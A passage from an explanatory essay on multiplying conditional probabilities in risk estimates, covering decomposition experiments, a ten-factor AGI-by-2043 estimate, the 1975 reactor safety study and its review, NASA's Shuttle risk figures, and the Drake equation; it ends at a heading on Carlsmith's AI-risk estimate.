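Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, multiplying the shares who get through each step. He said that these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gave no figures. Yudkowsky had offered two examples of failure, one of which Kaufman disputed. Kaufman wrote that people would need many more examples to find out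 whether the method helps or hurts.

### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists had been collecting such examples since the 1970s, using questions with known answers. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton business school questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students in each class answered directly. The others estimated the parts, which for tobacco included the population, the share who smoked, how much each smoker used and how much of the crop was exported. The experimenters then combined these estimates.

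They measured error as a ratio, so an answer five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5. They made 13 comparisons, each covering one question in one group of students. Splitting the question did significantly better in nine of them and worse in only one, by a negligible amount. On the tobacco question, 64 per cent of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the answers built from parts.

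Splitting a question into parts did not always produce a good answer, though. Students were asked how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia pupils had sent to a radio station's contest. Those who answered directly were typically wrong by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another. Splitting reduced these errors, but they were still factors of 148 and 185. The students also received a ready-made list of parts, whereas people who estimate existential risks have to make their own. In a small test, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people split two of the problems themselves. These people did worse than 11 others who received the parts, although with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

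MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988, in which people estimated quantities such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States in a year. It was one of the two studies that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed. On six problems where the true number was very large and people disagreed widely, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five problems where the numbers were smaller and people roughly agreed, the error rose from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

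They then tested this pattern in a new experiment with 280 people and ten questions, randomly assigning each person to answer directly or in parts. The table shows the factor by which answers were typically off in each condition.

| Quantity | Direct answer | Answer from parts |
|---|---|---|
| *Large numbers* | | |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
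| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| *Small numbers* | | |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. It did worst on the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed as much about each part of that question as about the total, so splitting it replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. Even for the population of the United States, which was one of the parts, the typical guess was wrong by a factor of two.

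MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting a question helps only if the total is hard to estimate and the parts are easier. People who worked from parts were still much too confident. On average they gave a 33 per cent chance that their answer was within 10 per cent of the true value, but only 9 per cent of the answers were.

In another experiment, reported in *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for ranges as well as best guesses. Splitting the question into parts did not significantly improve either, whether people were given the parts or chose their own. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, while those who worked from parts tended to guess too high. A shared bias like this could support an objection to a class of calculations, but it runs in the opposite direction to the one Yudkowsky described.

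These results are evidence against calling the method doomed. But they give little support for multiplying factors that nobody knows much about, because splitting estimates into such factors did the most harm in the experiments.

### Whether the results apply to probabilities

Most of these experiments were about quantities such as wheat and tobacco, not chains of probabilities. A guess about the wheat harvest can be ten times too high as easily as ten times too low, but a guess about a stage with a true probability of 95 per cent has almost no room to be too high. Even careless errors therefore tend to make the estimate for a long chain of likely stages too low, without any bias in the estimator. For the same reason, the upward tendency that Henrion and colleagues found for quantities may not appear in such chains.

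Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, did study probabilities. They asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions, and compared direct answers with answers calculated from conditional probabilities. The calculated ones were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered again later. In its simplest form, this kind of calculation takes a related event B and works out

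P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

This is an average over two cases, which reduces the effect of an error in either one. If B has a probability of one half and the guess for A given B is 0.1 too low, the result is only 0.05 too low. Kleinmuntz and colleagues partly credit the method with making people's answers less extreme. Less extreme answers often improve an average, but in a chain of ten likely stages they are the problem Yudkowsky warned about. The result is good evidence that people can give useful conditional probabilities, but much weaker evidence that multiplying ten of them gives a reliable answer.

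Experiments also give evidence of Yudkowsky's second fault, that people forget other routes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among its branches. Another group saw a tree with three main branches missing, and should have moved all of those branches' breakdowns to "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that when branches are removed, people usually move only part of the missing probability to that last branch.

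Giving too little weight to possibilities missing from a list can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on what the list contains. Someone who lists ways cryonics could fail, as Kaufman did, will tend to underweight failures he has not thought of, so his estimate of the chance of revival will be too high. Someone who lists routes to a catastrophe will tend to underestimate its probability for the same reason. If he lists the steps of a single route and treats it as the only one, he gives the missing routes no weight at all.

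None of these experiments tested long chains of conditional probabilities about a single future event, like those Silver and Kaufman produced. To test them, someone would have to collect many such forecasts, wait for the outcomes and compare the forecasts with direct guesses made at the same time. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that multiplying many likely stages gives too low a probability, but we don't know by how much.

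### Ten factors for AGI by 2043

A later calculation is easier to examine because its factors and reasons are public. In 2023 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about its views on AI. One question was how likely it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2043. AGI here means AI that can learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to about 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten factors to get 0.4 per cent. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, was familiar with the field.

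| Factor, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
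| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defended theirs against the first two faults. They said that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that their probabilities were truly conditional, with some differing a lot from the unconditional ones. They thought, for example, that in a world on track for AGI, war and regulation would become more likely and companies would build chip factories far faster than today. They invited readers to put in their own numbers, but predicted that few would get above 10 per cent.

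One online critic argued that any such product is almost certainly too low. He reasoned that even a good forecaster has perhaps a 90 per cent chance of not underestimating the first factor, 80 per cent for the second, and so on down to 50 per cent for the sixth. Multiplying these gives an 8 per cent chance of underestimating none of the six. His argument relies on the method it criticises, since it also multiplies middling guesses across six stages. His conclusion doesn't follow either, because one factor that is too low can be offset by another that is too high.

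Looking at the individual factors is more useful. The last five are the chances of avoiding various events that could derail progress, and their product is 38 per cent. A critic might suspect that they count some dangers already included in earlier factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that the sanctions following a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. If chip production has expanded massively by 2043, such a war has probably not happened, so the chance of avoiding derailment by war should be well above the 70 per cent they give. They mention in a footnote that some factors might fit better in another order, and their product is correct if the 46 per cent for expanding production assumes that nothing derails it. But even if all five factors only repeated dangers included in the others, removing them would raise the total to just 1.1 per cent.

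The first five factors matter much more, and they probably depend on one another in the way Trump's stages did. If researchers find the algorithms for AGI well before 2043, this suggests that the whole problem is easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, and therefore that fast learning and cheap operation are easier too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is easy in this sense, and that each of the first five factors then has a probability of 90 per cent. Keeping their figures for the other five, this possibility alone contributes

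0.1 × 0.9^5 × 0.38 = 0.022

to the total. That is 2.2 per cent, more than five times their whole estimate. To keep the total at 0.4 per cent, they would have to give such an easy world a probability of less than 2 per cent, even if AGI were impossible in every other case. Few people are in a position to be so sure of that. They do say that their probabilities are conditional, but none of the first five exceeds 60 per cent, however much has already gone well.

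Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put most effort into the lowest factor, the cost of running AGI. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI needs a number within four orders of magnitude of that, in either direction. They judged the computers of 2023 to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by at most two within 15 years. On these figures, AGI would have to manage with about a thousandth of the brain's calculations. If the 80 per cent is spread evenly over the eight orders of magnitude, and half of the remaining 20 per cent lies below them, the chance of this is 20 per cent, close to their estimate of 16 per cent. The factor therefore rests on a comparison with the brain that a critic can attack directly, not just on a cautious guess from the middle of the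 scale.

The definition of AGI also lowers the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish dangers in which AI takes over ordinary work on a huge scale from those in which a superintelligent system does one exceptional thing, such as designing a lethal virus. They acknowledge that cost hardly matters for something the system has to do only once. Cheap robots and a vast supply of chips may not be necessary either. So someone who reads 0.4 per cent as the chance that AI becomes dangerous by 2043 treats optional stages as required. The calculation may still be sound for the question the contest asked.

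By October 2026, more than three of the roughly twenty years had passed, and none of the five derailments had stopped the development of AI. If those risks were spread evenly over the period, three years without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38 to about 44 per cent, and the total probability from 0.40 to 0.46 per cent. The increase should be smaller than this, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches.

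Progress in AI since 2023 bears mainly on the first two factors. A reader who set both to 100 per cent because of that progress would get 1.7 per cent. If he also granted that AGI will be cheap enough to run, he would get 10 per cent, the bottom of the judges' range. To go higher, he would have to argue about robots, factories and governments, or explain why cheap AGI would get the robots and factories built sooner. Evidence on the cost factor should arrive soonest, since companies publish what they charge for their models, but it is difficult to decide how much human work an hour of a model's time replaces.

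## Reactor accidents and the Space Shuttle: a method kept and a method dropped

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no records to consult for most of their ten factors, because nobody has built AGI. Engineers who estimate the chance of a nuclear accident do have records of how often parts such as pumps, valves and cables fail. In the 1970s American engineers used these records to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, although no commercial reactor of the type they studied had yet had such an accident. The official review criticised their work severely but also recommended using the method more widely. NASA, by contrast, gave up the method after an unwelcome calculation.

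### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks at an invented rate of once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling should then start. If it fails, the core melts, and the molten fuel may break out of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

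| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9998 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.9 | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1 | 1 in 50 million |

The figure of 0.0002 for the failure of emergency cooling comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the cooling fails if its power supply fails or if both of its pumps fail. The power supply fails one time in 10,000 and each pump one time in 100. Both pumps have to fail together, so the engineer multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 to get 0.0001. Either cause is enough to stop the cooling, so she adds the 0.0001 for the power supply to the 0.0001 for the pumps and gets 0.0002.

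Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a flood, that also stops the other pump. The chance that both fail rises to about 0.0011, and the chance that the cooling fails to about 0.0012, six times the first answer. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures. Someone who leaves them out makes the same mistake as the parent who forgot that snow makes a school closure more likely.

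Each path through an event tree is a Fermi calculation with conditional probabilities. Its factors are usually better documented than those in an estimate of extinction risk, because many of them come from records of how often pumps break and valves stick. Engineers also draw a tree for each way an accident could begin and add up the results, which answers Yudkowsky's complaint about forgotten routes as long as they have thought of all the important ones. They have to guess the factors for which they have no records, and these guesses matter much more when people apply fault trees to something like nuclear war.

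### The estimate of 1975

For a long time officials doubted that anyone could calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts in 1957, which put the probability of a worst-case accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

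The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. His team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melting somewhere in the United States. The team thought the true probability might be up to five times higher or lower, or between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

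They predicted that most core melts would kill nobody. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and said a meteor was equally likely to do so. They acknowledged that nobody could prove they had included every kind of accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

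### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

In 1977 the regulator appointed seven people, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Some had criticised it, some had defended it and others had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) first judged the method. They called it sound and said it was incorrect to describe it as fundamentally flawed, "since it is just an implementation of logic". Byrnes later gave much the same reply to people who dismiss calculations for having several stages.

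Lewis and colleagues also defended the use of guesses. For Rasmussen's study, engineers had guessed the probabilities of particular steps, not the overall chance of a core melt. They usually knew these steps from experience, and experienced people can guess such probabilities accurately. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds closely match the results over the long run. They worried about very large errors only where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

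The reviewers' main complaint was about the error range. They were sure that a factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the right factor was, and they gave specific reasons:

- The data were thin, and the team had sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few observations.
- The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many reactors lacked a device that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in the boiling-water reactor the team had studied.
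- Some uncertainties had dropped out along the way, including those about the biological effects of radiation.
- The team had not shown convincingly that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.
- Their formula for common-cause failures was arbitrary.

The last complaint is worth following through the numbers. Control rods stop the chain reaction in a reactor, and the team wanted to know the chance that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10^-12. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, it is 10^-6. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

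√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary average of the same two numbers is close to 10^-6, hundreds of times higher. There was no good reason to prefer one average to the other, and the lower bound was absurd because it depended on assuming that the rods could not fail from a common cause. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

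They then compared the study with experience. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system out of action, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. If operators test the system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is out of action at any given time is therefore roughly 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the study's estimate of the chance that it would fail when needed. Anyone who accepts this criticism can redo the calculation with the new number.

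Other faults mattered little. Critics had objected to the kind of statistical curve the team fitted to nearly all its data. Some of the fits were poor, but the reviewers thought this was unlikely to change a result by more than a factor of two or three. They also called one adjustment "plain wrong" although it raised the estimated risk, and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

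Several other errors made the estimate too high. The team adopted cautious assumptions from the regulator's rules and gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as they did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Common-cause failures and overlooked accidents probably made the estimate too low. Lewis and colleagues could not weigh these errors against each other, so they refused to say whether the estimate was too high or too low overall. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In the 2011 thread, by contrast, multifoliaterose looked for errors in only one direction.

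One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, went further than the rest. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out only frequencies above about one per 100 reactor-years, with 95 per cent confidence. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, so nearly all the reassurance came from the calculation. Von Hippel's objection applies to a whole class of calculations, those of very rare accidents in complicated machines, and he could hold it while accepting the logic of fault trees.

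The reviewers also blamed both sides for the poor quality of the debate. The calculations in the report by Rasmussen's team were very hard to follow from beginning to end, so critics struggled to find the factors to dispute. Critics, in turn, had sent in many comments that contained no evidence of an error. The reviewers complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". The useful criticisms got lost among the others, and some of the regulator's staff became so defensive that they kept defending the control-rod calculation.

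### The regulator's answer and Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's main findings and repeated the criticism that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent comments. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it did not abandon event trees and fault trees.

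Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The Three Mile Island accident combined a disturbance that forces a shutdown, a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in September 1978 that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this. The accident therefore supported the view of Lewis and colleagues that the method was good at identifying sources of risk. It was also consistent with the team's prediction that most core melts would kill nobody. But the reactor came from a different manufacturer than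 either of the two reactors the team had studied. The accident was therefore a reminder that the error range depended on how much the team had assumed in extending its results to other plants.

It is harder to say what one accident shows about how often cores melt. The table compares the 1975 estimate, and both ends of its range, with what has happened since. The reactor-year totals are also rough estimates. For example, about 100 American reactors running for some 50 years gives 5,000 reactor-years.

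| Experience since the study | Expected at 1 in 100,000 | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Expected at 1 in 4,000 | Cores that melted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979, about 200 reactor-years | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| United States to 2026, about 5,000 reactor-years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Similar reactors worldwide to 2026, about 15,000 reactor-years | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 4 |

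After the core melt in 1979, the estimate looked far too low. Even the highest frequency in the team's range gave only about a 5 per cent chance of a core melt so soon. The United States has not had another since, so its record is now one in 5,000 reactor-years. That is not surprising if the true frequency is one in 20,000, because the chance of at least one core melt over that period would be about 22 per cent.

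The worldwide record is less favourable. Three more cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, which brings the frequency to about one in 4,000, at the top of the 1975 range, or about one in 7,500 if Fukushima counts as one accident. These figures exclude the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, where the reactor was of a very different type. A single earthquake and the tsunami that followed it disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so this was a common-cause failure with an external cause, and the reviewers had doubted the study's treatment of both. However, Rasmussen's team had estimated the risk only for American reactors, so the worldwide record is a harder test than their estimate was meant to meet.

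The 1975 estimate was therefore probably too low, but perhaps by no more than a factor of five. The reviewers could still have been right about the error range, because they objected that the team had no good grounds for such a narrow one. Some of the errors in the estimate may have cancelled, as they did in the guess about American high schools.

Even the nuclear industry largely shared the complaint about uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the review with the work of the electricity industry's own research institute, concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. If the estimate were that much too high, the chance of even one core melt in the 5,000 American reactor-years would have been only a few per cent, so Three Mile Island is fairly strong evidence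 against that conclusion about the estimate.

### What the regulator kept

Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to compare accidents, to decide what to research and to find the weak points in a reactor. Comparisons are often more reliable than the estimate of overall frequency. If the team's failure rate for pumps was three times too low, every accident that requires one pump to fail is three times more likely than they thought, but the ranking of those accidents stays the same. The study had already traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one reactor to a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it, and they did not need to know whether the overall frequency was one in 4,000 or one in 100,000.

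The reviewers were much more cautious about the overall risk. Where the data were poor, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a point estimate, and they wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty in each factor through to the final result. If they had rejected the method along with the number, the regulator would have lost the comparisons too.

The regulator also began to collect better data. In 1982 it published an analysis of 19,400 reports of problems at American plants between 1969 and 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The analysts identified 52 events that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. They ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The fire's rank supports the reviewers' doubts about the claim that fires hardly mattered. Near misses are far more common than core melts, so they can reveal a mistake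 in one factor of an estimate long before anyone could check the total.

In a later study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that experience had revealed failures that were less well recognised in 1975, including leaking pump seals and unexpected dependencies between systems. It had also revealed new ways to rescue a reactor during an accident, so again some corrections raised the estimated risk and others lowered it. The Commission says it published a draft in 1987, changed it substantially after public comment, and put a second version through two peer reviews. It advised caution about any calculated frequency of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the analysts might have left out some accidents. The objection to very small probabilities in the Large Hadron Collider case rested on the same reasoning, but here the regulator gave a rough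 threshold below which the objection applies.

### NASA's decision to do without numbers

NASA hired General Electric during the Apollo programme to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the answer was "less than 5 percent". Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, recalled that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and ended the effort. The story relies on Cohen's memory, and NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces its version with "Legend has it".

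If the figure is genuine, the administrator had good reason to distrust it. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven crews came home. If each mission had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would be about one in ten million. Engineers may have fixed many of the faults that the calculation assumed, but small errors in the estimates for individual parts can also easily produce such a low number. If 300 parts must all work and each has a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance of success is 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. The administrator could have asked General Electric to compare its figures for the most important parts with test results, which might have produced a much better estimate.

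NASA instead relied on engineers' lists of what could fail and how serious the consequences would be. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain why such lists are a poor measure of risk. Suppose the failure of one part would destroy a spacecraft, but that part fails only once in 100,000 flights. Two other parts back each other up, so the spacecraft is destroyed only if both fail. If each fails once in 100 flights, and a tenth of those failures affect both, the pair will destroy the spacecraft about once in 1,000 flights. The single part gets the more serious rating, although the pair is about a hundred times more likely to destroy the spacecraft.

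People at NASA still had beliefs about the risk after giving up the calculations. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives NASA's estimate before the accident as one in 10,000, citing Bryan O'Connor, who directed Shuttle operations. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at one in 78.

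NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights. Its paper *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes an analysis that combined a modern risk assessment with 30 years of flight experience. A press report on the analysis, reproduced on collectSPACE, gives a risk of one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight | Losses expected in 25 flights |
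|---|---|---|
| Managers before the accident, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 |
| NASA before the accident, according to O'Connor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 0.25 |
| Study for NASA after the accident | 1 in 78 | 0.32 |
| NASA's later analysis | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 2.6 |

NASA actually lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. Its later figures may be somewhat too high, since they imply only a 7 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. NASA also had the benefit of hindsight when it calculated them. But the managers' figures were far too low. Over the whole programme NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, so the engineers' rough figure was by far the most accurate of those made before the accident.

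Without a risk analysis, NASA's managers went on believing that the Shuttle was extremely safe, and engineers had no calculation whose factors they could dispute. A fault tree would at least have required someone to write down how often the booster joints failed.

*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, another paper from the agency, calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of both Shuttle disasters. It argues that NASA designed an unnecessarily dangerous vehicle because it assumed that good engineering would make it safe. That explanation is plausible for the design but hard to prove. The managers already had an estimate of one in 100 from their own engineers, and might have ignored the same number in a formal report. The paper itself names a mistaken decision to launch as the direct cause of the Challenger accident.

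NASA eventually took the method up again. According to NASA's rules, signed by O'Connor, engineers generally use probabilistic risk assessment, as the method is now called, for unlikely but very serious events with few data. The analysis can still leave out possible accidents, and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) proposed leaving a margin for them. For example, if NASA will accept a risk of at most one in 100 and expects the unknown dangers to be as large as the known ones, the calculated risk should be no higher than one in 200. The size of the margin is also a guess, but engineers can check it against the record of earlier spacecraft.

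## Single numbers or ranges: the Drake equation and Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

In their review of the reactor study, Lewis and colleagues asked analysts to carry the uncertainty in each factor through to the final result. Forty years later, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, did this for a well-known estimate of the number of alien civilisations and got a very different answer. Froolow, a health economist, then applied their correction to an estimate of the risk from AI and concluded that the risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought. The correction works for the estimate of alien civilisations, but most of the reduction in the AI estimate comes from the way Froolow averaged his numbers.

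### The Drake equation

In 1950 Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning aliens. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. This puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox.

People usually estimate the number of civilisations with an equation named after the astronomer Frank Drake:

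N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect. The table explains the factors and gives the ranges Sandberg and colleagues used.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of those planets where life arises | almost 0 to 1 |
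| fi | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of civilisations that we could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Scientists have nearly always used a point estimate for each factor. Their answers run from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations, and nearly two thirds are above 100. Many of these scientists admit that some of their numbers are guesses, but then multiply the guesses as if they were sure of them. Sandberg and colleagues object to the point estimates, not to the multiplication, because someone who puts a single number on the origin of life is claiming to know something that nobody knows.

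### How an average of 100 civilisations can leave the galaxy empty

They illustrate the problem with an invented example. The probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, and all anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, every value being equally likely. The obvious point estimate is the midpoint, 0.1. Multiplying nine of these gives one in a billion, so in a galaxy of 100 billion stars one should expect 100 civilisations. The chance that there are none is

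(1 − 10^-9)^(10^11) ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

On this calculation, an empty galaxy would be astonishing.

Suppose a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the nine values, and repeats this many times. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but it is pulled up by a few draws in which most of the factors are high, which produce thousands of civilisations. Half of the draws give an expected number below about nine, a quarter give less than one, and about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. Anyone this uncertain about the factors should not be surprised to find no other civilisations.

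Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the Drake equation itself. In one calculation they drew each factor at random from the values that scientists had published, and in another they drew from their own ranges.

| | Published values | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilisations | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
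| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

These are the chances before taking into account that we have seen no aliens. Doing so raises the 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6 per cent. Finding no radio signals in a search of nearby stars raises it very little, but the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raises it a great deal.

In a popular explanation of the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg defends drawing numbers from a collection of guesses on the grounds that the published values show what informed people consider reasonable. The values probably lean towards optimism, since sceptics write fewer papers on the subject, so they make an empty galaxy look less likely than it should. Some scientists also tend to choose high values throughout and others low ones, and drawing each factor separately breaks up these patterns.

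### The range for the origin of life

The result depends mainly on the share of habitable planets where life arises. That share depends on how quickly life forms in a given volume of suitable material, how much of the material there is and how long it lasts. Sandberg and colleagues think we are uncertain about how long the material lasts by a factor of 1,000, and about how much there is by a factor of at least 10^20. We know even less about the rate, because life may require long molecules to come together in the right order by chance. Sandberg and colleagues therefore took one origin of life per planet as their central estimate, but assumed that the true figure could easily be 50 orders of magnitude higher or lower. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, this range gives a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

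A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Sandberg and colleagues had not justified the range their result depends on, and that more plausible ranges bring the paradox back. In addition, most of the factors are fractions that cannot exceed 1, so wide ranges add many very low values and hardly any high ones.

If the uncertainty about the origin of life were typically 5 orders of magnitude in either direction instead of 50, and everything else stayed the same, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would fall from 52 to about 31 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38 to less than 1 per cent. The criticism of the range's width therefore seriously weakens the claim about the universe, but weakens the claim about the galaxy much less. It is a specific criticism of one range, so someone can accept it and still agree that point estimates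 are misleading here.

Some people have taken the absence of aliens as a bad sign for humanity, because one explanation is that civilisations soon destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues found that this absence lowers the estimates for the most uncertain factors far more than the others. The median share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence, while the median lifespan of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. The absence of aliens is therefore evidence that life is rare, but only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. This would change if our uncertainty about the equation's early factors covered less than seven orders of magnitude.

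### Carlsmith's six factors

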